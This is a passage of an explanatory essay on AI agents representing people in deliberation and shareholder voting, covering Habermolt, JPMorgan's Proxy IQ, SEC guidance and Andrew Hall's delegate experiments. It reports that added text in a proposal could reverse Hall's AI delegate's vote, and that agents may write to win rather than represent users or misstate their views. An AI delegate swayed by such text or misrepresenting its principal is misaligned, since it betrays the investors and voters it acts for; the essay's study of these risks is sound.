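
Habermolt's process produced the most representative statements, but they were vague. A score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction without specifics, such as saying that AI systems should be transparent. Low and colleagues conclude that being specific trades off against being representative, because some agents will reject a statement that names an institution and a deadline. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. Asking for specifics makes a statement much less representative by the GPT judge's scores, but only slightly less representative and nearly twice as actionable by the Claude judge's.

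Agents on Habermolt both write statements and vote on them, so they might write to win rather than to represent their users. This worry turned out to be less serious than the researchers expected, since the methods that separated writing from ranking did worse. Low and colleagues suggest that a model could rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. The agents would then have to vote again, since they are most likely to disagree about the added details.

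All these scores are also accurate only if the agents' memories and opinions reflect what users think. If an agent has misunderstood its user, a statement that suits the user badly can still score very well.

### Users who never came back

Habermolt relies on users to catch such mistakes, but of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the website, only 8 had ever revised one. This doesn't show how often the agents were wrong, because some users may have been happy with what they read and others may never have looked. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their own account of the project from July 2026, Low and Duys suggest that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything.

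Users made few corrections, and about half of these followed a special reminder email. Some users softened claims that were too strong. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions forbid hedging, which may partly explain such overstatements. Other users added a consideration that the agent had left out, and one complained that he could not tell what his opinion meant. Another user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

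Low and colleagues found two further problems with revision. The website can't distinguish between a user correcting a mistake and a user changing her mind. And a correction to the agent's memory affects only future opinions, so if the agent has made the same mistake in 20 discussions, the user must find and fix all 20 opinions herself.

Low and Duys also warn of dangers they did not measure. The interview can shape the view it is supposed to record. A parent may lean towards a social media ban if asked about children's mental health, but against it if asked whether the state should control what teenagers do online. Someone could also send in several agents, or have an agent take a more extreme position than her own. Low and Duys argue that if users never return, the agents will come to reflect the companies that built the models.

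### What people tell their agents

The errors on Habermolt could all be honest ones, but a user may also have reasons to tell her agent less than she knows. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with a game-theoretic model. It has two members, Alice and Bob, who each want the group to choose a certain point on a line. Their agents begin with a default guess $\mu_G$ about what people in general want. Member $m$, whose true preference is $\theta_m$, chooses how much to reveal, $\alpha_m$, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). On average, her agent then reports

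$$E[\theta'_m]=\lambda(\alpha_m)\,\theta_m+[1-\lambda(\alpha_m)]\,\mu_G$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The group's decision $\theta_T$ is the average of the two reports. Each member wants to minimise

$$L_m=(\theta_m-\theta_T)^2+c(\alpha_m)$$

which adds the squared distance between the decision and her preference to the cost of informing her agent, such as time or lost privacy.

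The main result is that members reveal more when their preferences lie on opposite sides of the default than on the same side. For example, let the default be 5, let $\lambda(\alpha)=\alpha$, and let the effort of revealing be $-\ln(1-\alpha)$, one of the forms that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations. If Alice wants 8 and Bob wants 2, each reveals about 89%. Their agents report roughly 7.7 and 2.3, and the decision is 5, the same as if Alice and Bob had taken part themselves. If both want 8, each reveals only 67%, because each can rely partly on the other's effort. Both agents then report 7, so the group chooses 7 instead of 8.

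The model also suggests that imperfect agents favour people whose views are close to the default. If Alice wants 8 and Bob wants 5.5, direct participation gives 6.75. With agents, Bob reveals nothing, Alice reveals about 81%, and the decision is about 6.2. Bob gets a better result without any effort, while people with unusual views, like Alice, have to work harder and still lose some influence.

Chen and colleagues also find that the members' combined preference loss is never lower with agents than with direct participation. Agents can still be worth using if taking part in person takes enough time and effort. The paper also concludes that nobody reveals everything, but this follows almost directly from its assumption that full disclosure carries an infinite penalty. The model covers only two people with one preference each, and only decisions made by averaging.

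In Chen and colleagues' model, Alice and Bob can withhold information but can't lie. A separate example shows what lying can achieve. Three club members want to spend 2, 5 and 8 thousand euros on a party, and each member's agent passes on whatever number the member gives it. If the club takes the average and everyone is honest, it spends 5 thousand. But if the third member tells her agent 17, the average becomes $(2+5+17)/3=8$, which is what she wants. If the club takes the median, the middle number, the result is 5 whether she says 8 or 17, so exaggerating gains her nothing. Saying less than 5 would only lower the result.

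The median doesn't protect the club against extra agents. If the third member sends two more that also ask for 8, the reports are 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8, and the median is 8. A rule against exaggeration therefore also needs a way to limit each person to one agent.

Habermolt can't switch to the median, because its agents rank written statements that don't fall along a single line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule for choosing a winner from rankings sometimes rewards a dishonest ranking if three or more options can win and no single voter always decides. This applies to the Schulze method too, though a user may find it hard to know which lie would help.

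*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,947 deliberations in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities, and another model wrote the group's decision. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Stating the numbers honestly helped more than exaggerating them. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later, or when they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models. So a person's influence could depend on how well she instructs her agent, and perhaps on which model she can afford.

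### More voices, or fewer people thinking?

The case for Habermolt is that it gives people a say in decisions they would otherwise miss. Citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen randomly chosen people study an issue for several weekends, are too expensive to hold for most decisions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the general difficulty that broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality often have to be traded off against each other.

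Habermolt produced a lot of opinions from a few users. But most of the opinions in the similarity comparison came from agents acting alone, so the number of opinions is a poor guide to how many people had thought about the questions. Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds as well as collect their views, and people who don't take part hear none of the arguments. Low and colleagues accept that most of this effect on people's views is lost when agents deliberate for them. A user might still reconsider after reading the group's statement, but the researchers have no way to measure how often that happens.

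Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) go further in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. They argue that people get worse at examining their own beliefs, listening and reaching a shared judgement without practice, and that agents which stand in for them remove the chance to practise. They judge a tool by whether people keep the ability when the tool is taken away, as people who learn arithmetic on an abacus do. They acknowledge that few tools have been tested this way, so the loss of skill is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding.

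Anthis and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people with agents revise their views. In a second experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget before and after each of three processes. Their own choices shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined a discussion with AI agents, and by 13.9 points when an agent represented them. The small difference suggests that having an agent doesn't stop people from changing their minds. But these were recruited participants who gave ratings while the process ran, so they were paying far more attention than a Habermolt user whose agent joins a discussion unannounced. Some of the shift may also have come from answering the same question twice. Most participants preferred to take part themselves.

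AI can also help people deliberate without standing in for them. *Agora* (2026) presents a tool that lets users revise a policy proposal and see how support would change among people whose real interviews the system holds, and their reasons. Users practise finding consensus, but they have to spend the time that Habermolt is meant to save.

Low and Duys mention this alternative and agree that much of the value of deliberation comes from taking part, and that learning what someone would prefer does not give an agent a mandate to act for her. They answer that agents should not replace people who are already taking part, and should speak only for people kept out by the cost of bringing them together.

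This answer is good for a tenant who would never have gone to the meeting about her rent, because her agent doesn't take away any practice she would have had. It is weaker for a tenant who used to go and now sends her agent because it is easier. Organisers may also stop paying for meetings once agents offer a cheaper way to consult people. Habermolt's data can't show how common either change would be, because its deliberations didn't decide anything that people would otherwise have met to discuss.

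## Shareholder votes guided by AI at JPMorgan and other funds

Shareholders vote at company meetings to elect directors, approve or reject mergers, and give their opinion on executive pay and on proposals from other shareholders. In January 2026, the asset management arm of the bank JPMorgan Chase replaced the firms that had advised it on these votes with its own AI tool.

Most savers don't vote on shareholder decisions. Someone with $10,000 in an index fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. The company that manages the fund normally casts the votes, usually without asking savers. Investors call this proxy voting, because a representative, or proxy, votes for shareholders who don't attend the meeting.

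### Why funds buy voting advice

A large asset manager may hold shares in thousands of companies. JPMorgan votes at more than 3,000 shareholder meetings a year. If each meeting had ten items to vote on, JPMorgan would make more than 30,000 decisions a year, most of them in the spring, when most American companies hold their annual meetings.

Researching a vote costs about the same however many shares a fund owns, so a small manager with stakes in the same companies as JPMorgan would have as much to read. The benefits of a better vote also go to every other shareholder, including rival funds. A manager therefore has little reason to spend much on each vote. A proxy adviser can study each company once and sell its recommendations to many funds, which favours large advisers. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have roughly 90% of the market by common estimates.

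Regulation added to the demand, as Daly (2026) explained in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. Brian Daly directs the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. He traced today's practice to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor said that managing a pension plan's shares included voting them, only for the benefit of the plan's members. The SEC included a similar principle in its 2003 rule on proxy voting. It also said then that a manager could sometimes decline to vote, for example when voting would cost the client more than it was worth. But over the following decades, nearly all managers adopted policies of voting every share.

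SEC staff also wrote letters, since withdrawn, indicating that managers could avoid conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to a proxy adviser. Managers then began to outsource ordinary votes too.

Mondaq's *US SEC Issues Supplementary Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers* describes voting systems that fill in a fund's ballots in advance with the proxy adviser's recommendations. The manager can change any of these votes, but that takes effort, and Daly said that many managers use the recommendations as their default instructions.

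Daly, a strong critic of proxy advisers, accused them of imposing their social and political views on companies. But a fund whose votes match ISS's recommendations may not have been influenced much by ISS. It may have chosen ISS because it already agreed with ISS's policies, and many votes are uncontroversial. Better evidence of influence would be funds changing their votes when ISS changes its recommendation for reasons unrelated to the company.

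### What JPMorgan changed

In an internal memo, JPMorgan's asset management arm set out its plan to stop using proxy advisers in the US. The bank called the move an industry first, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). CNBC's *JPMorgan’s Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors* reported that the bank said it no longer needed outside firms to collect data or recommend votes, because its new tool, Proxy IQ, would gather and analyse data from 3,000 annual meetings.

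Accounts differ on how much JPMorgan relies on Proxy IQ. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that the bank would "rely solely" on it. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, a law firm's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, described the tool as assisting with votes. They wrote that it manages the voting process and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose a fund's investments.

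If the second account is right, Proxy IQ is an AI adviser rather than a delegate, because a person can still reject its recommendations. The difference would be small in practice if portfolio managers approved long lists of recommendations without reading them.

Torrenzano put JPMorgan's client assets at more than $7 trillion, but Proxy IQ guides votes on only part of that. Clients' bonds and cash carry no votes at company meetings, and Paul, Weiss' *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties With ISS and Glass Lewis* (2026) notes that the change applies only in the United States.

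JPMorgan also had reasons to drop the proxy advisers that had little to do with AI. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had criticised them for years. In December 2025, President Trump had directed the SEC by executive order to consider stricter rules for the advisers and to examine whether managers who follow their advice on environmental and social questions breach their duties to clients. So JPMorgan's decision isn't strong evidence that Proxy IQ gives better advice than ISS.

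JPMorgan doesn't appear to have disclosed which AI model Proxy IQ uses, what instructions it follows, how often it makes mistakes, how often portfolio managers overrule it, or whether it fills in ballots in advance, as the proxy advisers' systems do. Funds have to describe their voting policies to investors, but a general policy leaves a lot undecided. If the policy is to support "reasonable" executive pay, for example, someone still has to tell the software what counts as reasonable.

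The 2026 voting season offers a partial check, because US funds must report their votes to the SEC every year and a researcher can compare how JPMorgan's funds voted before and after the change. However, the proposals that reached a vote in 2026 may have differed from earlier ones, because in November 2025 the SEC stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. Comparing JPMorgan's votes with those of similar managers that kept ISS, on the same proposals, would be more informative. Neither comparison would show how often portfolio managers corrected the tool, because the reports give only the final votes.

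### Conflicts of interest and outside suppliers

Moving the advice in-house may bring back the conflicts of interest that outsourcing was meant to avoid. JPMorgan lends to and advises many large companies, and its funds vote on those companies' directors. A vote against a chief executive's pay could annoy a client of the bank. Proxy advisers can also have conflicts, if a related business sells consulting to the companies they cover, but they don't lend to those companies.

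An AI tool could offer some protection against this conflict if JPMorgan fixed the tool's instructions before the voting season, recorded every vote where a person overruled it, and let an outside auditor read the record. But if staff could quietly rewrite the instructions before a sensitive vote, the tool would make the conflict harder to see, because the vote would seem to come from a neutral system.

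Wells Fargo, another large American bank, instead has an arrangement with Broadridge, which handles much of the technical side of shareholder voting. The supplier of an outside system mostly carries out instructions if the manager writes the voting policy, but it may end up with the kind of influence that ISS had if the manager picks one of its ready-made policies.

Companies may find investor votes harder to predict. *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, “Proxy IQ”* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers, calls the new period a "fragmentation era" for these votes and expects more work and perhaps some surprises. A company that once studied two advisers' policies may now have to guess how each large manager's software will interpret its documents. But some variety is probably good for the market as a whole. If one manager's tool misreads a merger agreement, the error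 affects only that manager's votes, whereas a mistake by ISS can affect many funds at once. That advantage would shrink if the managers' tools all ran on the same few AI models.

### Daly's case for AI

Daly ended his January speech with what he called a plug for AI. He was speaking in his official capacity as division director but not for the Commission, so his remarks are not SEC rules. In the speech, which CLS Blue Sky Blog reprinted in full as *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026), he invited managers to imagine an AI agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before a meeting. The agent would judge each proposal against the manager's stated values and recommend a vote at almost no cost. Daly said that people must train such agents and review their output, and that AI should enhance human judgement, not replace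 it.

Reviewing the AI's recommendations could easily cost more than the recommendations themselves. Spending five minutes on each of 30,000 votes would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. JPMorgan can afford that, but a small manager attracted by nearly free advice may not. A sensible compromise would be to review every contested vote closely, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

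Daly's worry about defaults also applies to AI. If managers rarely change the recommendations ISS fills in for them, they probably won't often change recommendations from a tool their own company built.

Cheap AI advice also weakens another of Daly's arguments. He asked why a manager should vote at all if voting is so burdensome that it needs extensive outside help. If AI makes an adequate vote nearly free, cost is no longer much of a reason to abstain, though there may be others, such as a client who doesn't want the manager taking positions on social questions.

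### The SEC's guidance of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Commission itself issued guidance, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. It focuses on passive strategies, such as index funds and funds that pick shares by formula. A manager and its client can agree on several alternatives to voting every share:

- Declining to vote, either on everything or on all but major matters such as mergers.
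- Voting "abstain", which helps a company reach its quorum, the minimum share of votes that must be present for a valid meeting.
- Mirror voting, in which the fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.
- Pass-through voting, in which the fund's own investors decide.

K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026) adds that managers can combine these arrangements, for example by using mirror or pass-through voting only on selected matters. Each arrangement requires full disclosure and the client's informed consent.

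Mirror voting can change a result even though it preserves the split among the votes cast. Suppose a merger needs the support of more than half of a company's 100 million shares. Index funds hold 30 million. Other shareholders cast 60 million votes, 70% of them (42 million) for the merger. If the index funds don't vote, the merger fails, because 42 million is less than half of all the shares. If they mirror the other shareholders, they add 21 million votes in favour, and the merger passes with 63 million.

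Mirror voting also gives more weight to the shareholders who still vote. If many of them follow ISS, the index funds will increase ISS's influence without buying its advice.

Funds can affect the outcome even when they don't vote for or against a proposal. The SEC cites research by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy estimating that about 3% of meetings would fail to reach a quorum if index funds didn't take part. Abstaining avoids this problem, but under some companies' rules an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

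The consent requirement gives savers in mutual funds limited control, because a fund's board can agree to mirror voting without asking each saver. The manager's client is legally the fund, and the board sets the scope of the manager's voting authority.

Neither the SEC's press release (2026) nor the introduction to the guidance mentions AI, but the duties in the guidance would still seem to apply to a manager that uses AI. A manager that votes for clients must have a reasonable understanding of their objectives, and must investigate enough to avoid basing its votes on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. Such an investigation should catch, for example, an AI summary that gets the price of a merger wrong.

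In a speech the next day, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he also urged them to rely less on any single source of voting advice. A manager that replaces ISS with one AI tool may still be relying on a single source.

### Standing instructions

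Small investors who own shares directly can already automate their votes without AI. Under a standing voting instruction, a shareholder tells a company once how to vote her shares, and the company applies the instruction at later meetings. Goldman Sachs's October 2026 plan works this way.

Mayer Brown's *New CFIs On Standing Voting Instructions In Retail Voting Programs* (2026) reports SEC staff answers from the same month that allow a company running one of these programmes to offer shareholders only one instruction, which is to vote as its board recommends.

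This differs from AI delegation because the shareholder's wishes don't have to be interpreted. She knows in advance that her vote will follow the board, though she doesn't know what the board will recommend. An AI delegate would read each proposal and could vote with the board on some and against it on others. That could represent her better, but it also gives the delegate more chances to misinterpret her wishes.

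In their answers, the staff also allow instructions to follow a third party's recommendations, and tell companies to consider whether shareholders will get those recommendations free and in time to override them. If the third party used an AI system to write its recommendations, the shareholder would have something close to an AI delegate, but one that gave everyone the same advice.

### An AI delegate for each investor

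BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street already let investors in some funds choose a voting policy from a menu, with options such as a focus on environmental and social issues or on religious values. Proxy advisers design many of these policies, so even an investor who uses the menu may be choosing between the advisers' products. Few investors use it, and in Vanguard's pilot only 2% of those eligible opted in.

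*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI delegate instead. The example is an investor who generally supports climate proposals but makes exceptions for industries in which she works or has a financial interest. No policy on a short menu is likely to match her preferences, and she won't have time to read hundreds of proposals a year.

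The investor would instruct the delegate herself by answering multiple-choice and open questions when she joined, and again when her views changed or an important topic was coming up. A language model would then estimate the probability that she would support each proposal. The model could use a written description of her preferences, or the developers could train it further on data about individual investors' preferences. The second method may be more accurate but could do badly on topics missing from the training data.

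The fund would then weight each investor by how much money she had put in:

$$v_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\qquad\qquad \text{estimated support}=\sum_i v_i\,\pi_i$$

Here $s_i$ is investor $i$'s stake in the fund, $v_i$ is her share of the voting power, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that she would support the proposal.

Fulay and colleagues leave two choices open. The fund could keep the probabilities as they are or round each one to a yes or no. It could then split its votes in proportion to the estimated support or cast them all with the majority. These sound like technical details, but they can decide the vote. Suppose a fund has three investors, with $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, and the model gives them probabilities of 55%, 20% and 10%. This is the share of the fund's votes that would go to the proposal:

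| | Votes split in proportion | All votes cast with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities kept | 40% | 0% |
| Each investor rounded to yes or no | 60% | 100% |

The same predictions can put the whole fund behind the proposal or against it, depending on whether they are rounded. Keeping the probabilities seems better for estimating what the investors want, because rounding counts the largest investor as a certain yes when the predicted chance is barely above 50%. The distortion could be worse with many investors. If each had a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, the rounded predictions would show unanimous support.

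Fulay and colleagues want each delegate to tell its investor how it voted and why, so that the investor can correct it. They also want researchers to compare the delegates' predictions with investors' real votes before funds rely on them. They suggest infrastructure that would let people audit the delegates' decisions and choose between models. No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and they call for trials with fund managers.

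They raise objections themselves. It isn't clear who would be legally responsible if a delegate misrepresented an investor. Models may predict some groups less accurately than others. Many similar delegates might move in the same direction, as automated traders did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Investors might also stop paying attention and gradually lose the ability to judge these questions.

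On the last point, Fulay and colleagues answer that most small investors take little part now, so a delegate could increase their influence, and its explanations might even get them interested. The claim about influence is convincing, but it is doubtful that explanations would get many investors interested, because few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents. People with a small stake in a fund have even less reason to read explanations of hundreds of votes.

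A more ambitious version of the proposal would have the delegate predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study each question. This might produce better decisions, but it would be much harder to check than a prediction of her present opinion, because she can't easily say what she would think after a month of study. The model might substitute its own default position, as often happened in Fulay's earlier simulations with invented voters. Fulay and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that the AI could show investors its conclusions for them to accept or reject.

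Fulay and colleagues compare AI delegates with investor assemblies, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors would discuss difficult trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund manager. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, is a co-author of both proposals. An assembly's members would hear each other's arguments, while AI delegates would mostly add up separate opinions. The two could be combined, with an assembly setting the fund's general policy and delegates departing from it for investors who had said they disagreed.

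### Who gains power

When managers follow ISS by default, ISS can change the votes of many funds by changing one policy, though any fund can overrule it or leave. With a tool like Proxy IQ, the fund manager has that power over its own votes. JPMorgan's change moved power from the proxy advisers to JPMorgan, and its clients still don't decide the votes. They may be better off, though, because the manager owes them legal duties and can consider their particular objectives. But a client who dislikes how the manager votes may have no remedy except to sell, and few people will leave a good pension fund over a vote on executive pay.

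Investors gain power only if their own instructions determine the vote, as under pass-through voting or with AI delegates. Even then, the manager would probably choose the model, write the interview questions and decide how to count the results. It would also have to decide how to handle investors who never respond. If investors holding 2% of a fund gave instructions and the manager voted the rest as it liked, those instructions would rarely change the result. If it voted the rest in the same proportions, a small and probably unusual group would control all of the fund's votes. The manager could instead guess the silent investors' views from their age and location, but the Brazilian experiment suggests that such guesses would often be wrong about individuals.

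Investors may need more control over some votes than others. A professional manager can probably judge better than most savers whether a merger price is too low, since that is largely a question of fact. But the manager has no special expertise in what investors value, which matters more when deciding whether a company should give up some profit to reduce pollution. A fund could reasonably keep the first kind of vote and hand the second to investors.

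However, investors may soon have fewer shareholder proposals to vote on. The SEC has proposed abolishing the federal rule that governs when companies must put these proposals on the ballot. Skadden's *Delaware Proposes Statutory Framework For Precatory Stockholder Proposals* (2026) describes a draft state law that could replace it for companies registered in Delaware. Listed companies worth less than $30 billion would not have to include any non-binding proposals, and even the largest would have to include at most three a year. Even an AI delegate that perfectly understood an investor's views could vote only on the proposals that reached the ballot.

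## Testing a voting delegate: do its votes follow its instructions?

After reports that JPMorgan was replacing its proxy advisers with AI, the political scientist Andrew Hall built an AI delegate for his own shareholder votes. He describes the results in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a post in his newsletter, Free Systems. The delegate recommended votes and left Hall to cast them, but its recommendations could have been submitted automatically.

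Hall first worked with Claude to write down his views on how companies should be run. He likes transparency, distrusts concentrated power, and dislikes proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He then gave the delegate, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a proposal he expected to be hard. It asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, at a time of controversy over the use of its technology in conflict zones. Hall's principles seem to give reasons to vote either way. A report would add transparency, but Hall saw the proposal as a political dispute outside the company's business. The delegate recommended voting no for that reason.

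This is encouraging, but a coin flip would have matched Hall on a single yes-or-no vote half the time. The matching reasons are slightly stronger evidence, but a model given a description of someone's views can often write a convincing argument for either side in that person's style, and Hall judged the answer after reading it. In a better test, he would vote on 50 proposals before seeing the delegate's recommendations.

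Hall also found that adding text to a proposal could reverse a delegate's vote. A delegate can therefore fail its principal even when it has understood her views. Its votes should change when she changes her mind about something relevant, but not when only the presentation of a proposal changes.

### Copying ISS

Hall's second system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, was meant to vote like ISS. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying executive pay to performance. He then compared the system's recommendations with ISS's on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the system agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them.

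The agreement rate shifted noticeably with small changes to the instructions, such as whether they emphasised "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". Hall doesn't say by how much. He concludes that JPMorgan can't escape ideology by using AI, because someone has to choose the principles the system applies.

A principal should want some of this sensitivity. Stakeholders include workers and customers as well as shareholders, so a delegate told to focus on stakeholders should sometimes vote differently from one told to focus on shareholders. It would be more worrying if two instructions with the same meaning produced different votes. Hall's post doesn't separate these cases, so it shows that wording matters but not how often the delegate responded to differences its principal would consider irrelevant.

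The 90% figure is also uncertain, because agreement on 32 of 35 proposals is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 97%. Hall seems to have adjusted the instructions until they worked well on these proposals, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower. And because he used real proposals from recent years, the model's training data may have included ISS's recommendations on some of them.

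*Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor?*, a post for the corporate governance research institute ECGI, describes a much larger test. The finance professors Matthew Souther and Choonsik Lee gave Meta's Llama 3.3 the text of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, along with management's replies and the relevant ISS guidelines. The model agreed with ISS about 74% of the time, and more often where the guidelines were explicit than where they left more to judgement. The share of applicable guidelines that ISS classed as "case-by-case" rose from under 15% in 2010 to nearly 45% in 2021.

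Llama 3.3 is an older model, and a current one might do better. But when a guideline requires judging each case on its merits, a delegate can follow it perfectly and still disagree with ISS, so agreement with ISS is only a rough measure of whether a delegate follows ISS's guidelines.

ISS may also depart from its own guidelines. Souther and Lee found that when a company had hired a governance consultant, the model was more likely to support a shareholder proposal that ISS opposed. A consultant may help a company explain itself better, so they don't claim that hiring one buys a favourable recommendation. They suggest using AI to check whether proxy advisers follow their published rules, not to replace the advisers.

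A delegate can also match ISS without giving good advice. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) judged a machine-learning model by share prices instead. When shareholders voted in line with the model's recommendation, the company's shares did about one percentage point better, relative to their expected return, than when shareholders voted against it. Following the model was also associated with better returns than following ISS. This evidence is useful to an investor who cares only about returns, but it doesn't show whether a vote on pollution matched an investor's values.

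### How much Hall's tests can show

Hall worked alone and tested his personal delegate on one proposal and the ISS system on 35. Anthropic has since replaced both models he used. He says one of his additions might be too risky for a real author to try, and another would look out of place in a real proposal. He also discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies.

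These limits make it hard to say how often a current delegate would fail. But Hall, who is not a hacker, says he reversed his delegate's vote in only about ten minutes. People with a financial stake in a vote would have far more time to look for weaknesses. The ISS system was much harder to sway than the same kind of model without ISS's principles, so detailed instructions seem to help.

### Proposals written for AI readers

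If many voters ask AI how to vote, the people who write proposals have a reason to write for the models. Hall compares this to search engines, which led website owners to write for the ranking software as well as for readers. He imagines a 2028 California election in which 40% of voters use AI help, and the people drafting a housing measure test its wording against the major models before filing it.

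A small effect on each voter could be enough to change a close result. Suppose a million people vote on the measure, 400,000 of them consult AI, and a third of those use the same model. If a change of wording reverses that model's advice and one in ten of its users switches sides as a result, the measure gains about 13,000 votes and its opponents lose as many, which moves the margin by 2.7 percentage points.

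Campaigners have long tested their slogans on voters, and some writing for AI readers could do good, because a proposal whose requirements are stated plainly is easier for both people and models to assess. Hall is concerned about wording that exploits a model's weaknesses without making the proposal clearer. Opposing campaigns can both use such wording, so the effects may partly cancel out, but the campaign that can afford more testing would have an advantage.

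Hall also expects lobbying to concentrate on a few systems. In his example, five years from now, three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes. A company or a campaigner would then study those three systems instead of trying to persuade millions of shareholders. Investors would depend on a slightly larger group of suppliers instead of on ISS and Glass Lewis.

### Board elections from 2023 to 2025

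Consultants have already started advising companies on how to influence the models in their favour. Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, studied board elections from 2023 to 2025 in which an activist shareholder, who wants the company to change, nominated candidates against the company's own. The three work for Kekst CNC (2026), a communications consultancy that sells advice to companies and so benefits if they believe they need a new strategy for AI.

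They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, how to vote in a set of contests. *Proxy Voting* (2026), a summary for company lawyers, puts the number at nearly 50. Shareholders can choose candidates from both sides, so a model could also recommend a split vote. The table shows the overall figures and those for the models that supported companies least and most often.

| | Company's candidates | Activist's candidates | Some of each |
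|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| Gemini | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 52% | 7% |

ISS supported the company's candidates in 56% of contests and Glass Lewis in 55%. Activists won at least one seat in 41% of the actual elections.

The difference between 45% and 37% is only about four contests in 50. The gap between the models and the proxy advisers is larger, at nearly 20 percentage points, but the advisers' figures seem to cover all contests in the period rather than only the selected ones. The results also vary by model. Gemini backed the company least often, but Perplexity recommended the activist's full list much more often, so which of the two favours activists more depends on how one counts split votes.

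A tilt towards activists isn't necessarily a mistake, because the comparison doesn't show which side deserved to win. Activists tend to pick companies that have done badly, and 73% of the recommendations in their favour mentioned a poor share price or poor returns. The models may be giving more weight to that public record than ISS does, or less weight to the disruption of replacing directors.

The models' advice was unstable, which is the most relevant result for a delegate. Estin and colleagues repeated identical questions at different times and from different places, and in 38% of the contests at least one model changed its vote. This doesn't mean that 38% of individual answers were unreliable, because a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would change its vote at least once in about 41% of contests if asked about each one five times. But an investor who asked only once couldn't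 know whether she had received the usual answer.

The models also relied heavily on the proxy advisers they might replace. They cited support from ISS or Glass Lewis in 71% of their recommendations for companies and 58% of those for activists. Yet the models sided with companies less often than either adviser did, so the reasons they gave may not fully explain their votes. The test used contests that were already over. In a live contest, a model might have to give its advice before ISS had published anything.

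Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the models cited, compared with 6% for leading business media. Estin and colleagues advise both sides to treat each model as a separate proxy adviser and tailor their material to it. They also suggest studying whether companies should issue more press releases to "flood the zone". A law firm writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (*Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*, 2026) also expects companies and activists to adapt their strategies. Neither source shows that these tactics change votes, but they show that Hall's incentive is already affecting the advice companies get.

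### Voting advice in elections

Tests of election advice can use a clearer standard than board contests, because a voter's policy answers can be compared with the parties' positions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ran such a test before the general election of October 2025. It used policy statements from two established voting websites, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build voter profiles that matched the positions of different parties. It asked four chatbots to name the three best parties for each profile (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

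According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. If they had matched every profile correctly, each party would have come first equally often. Several parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

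The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, because one large party on each side drew most of the profiles near it. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that models default to well-known parties as a safe choice and struggle to tell similar parties apart. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were also the two parties forecasters expected to win the most seats. Favouring popular parties is a bad way to advise a voter, who may be asking in order to find a small party that suits her better, though it would make sense for predicting her vote.

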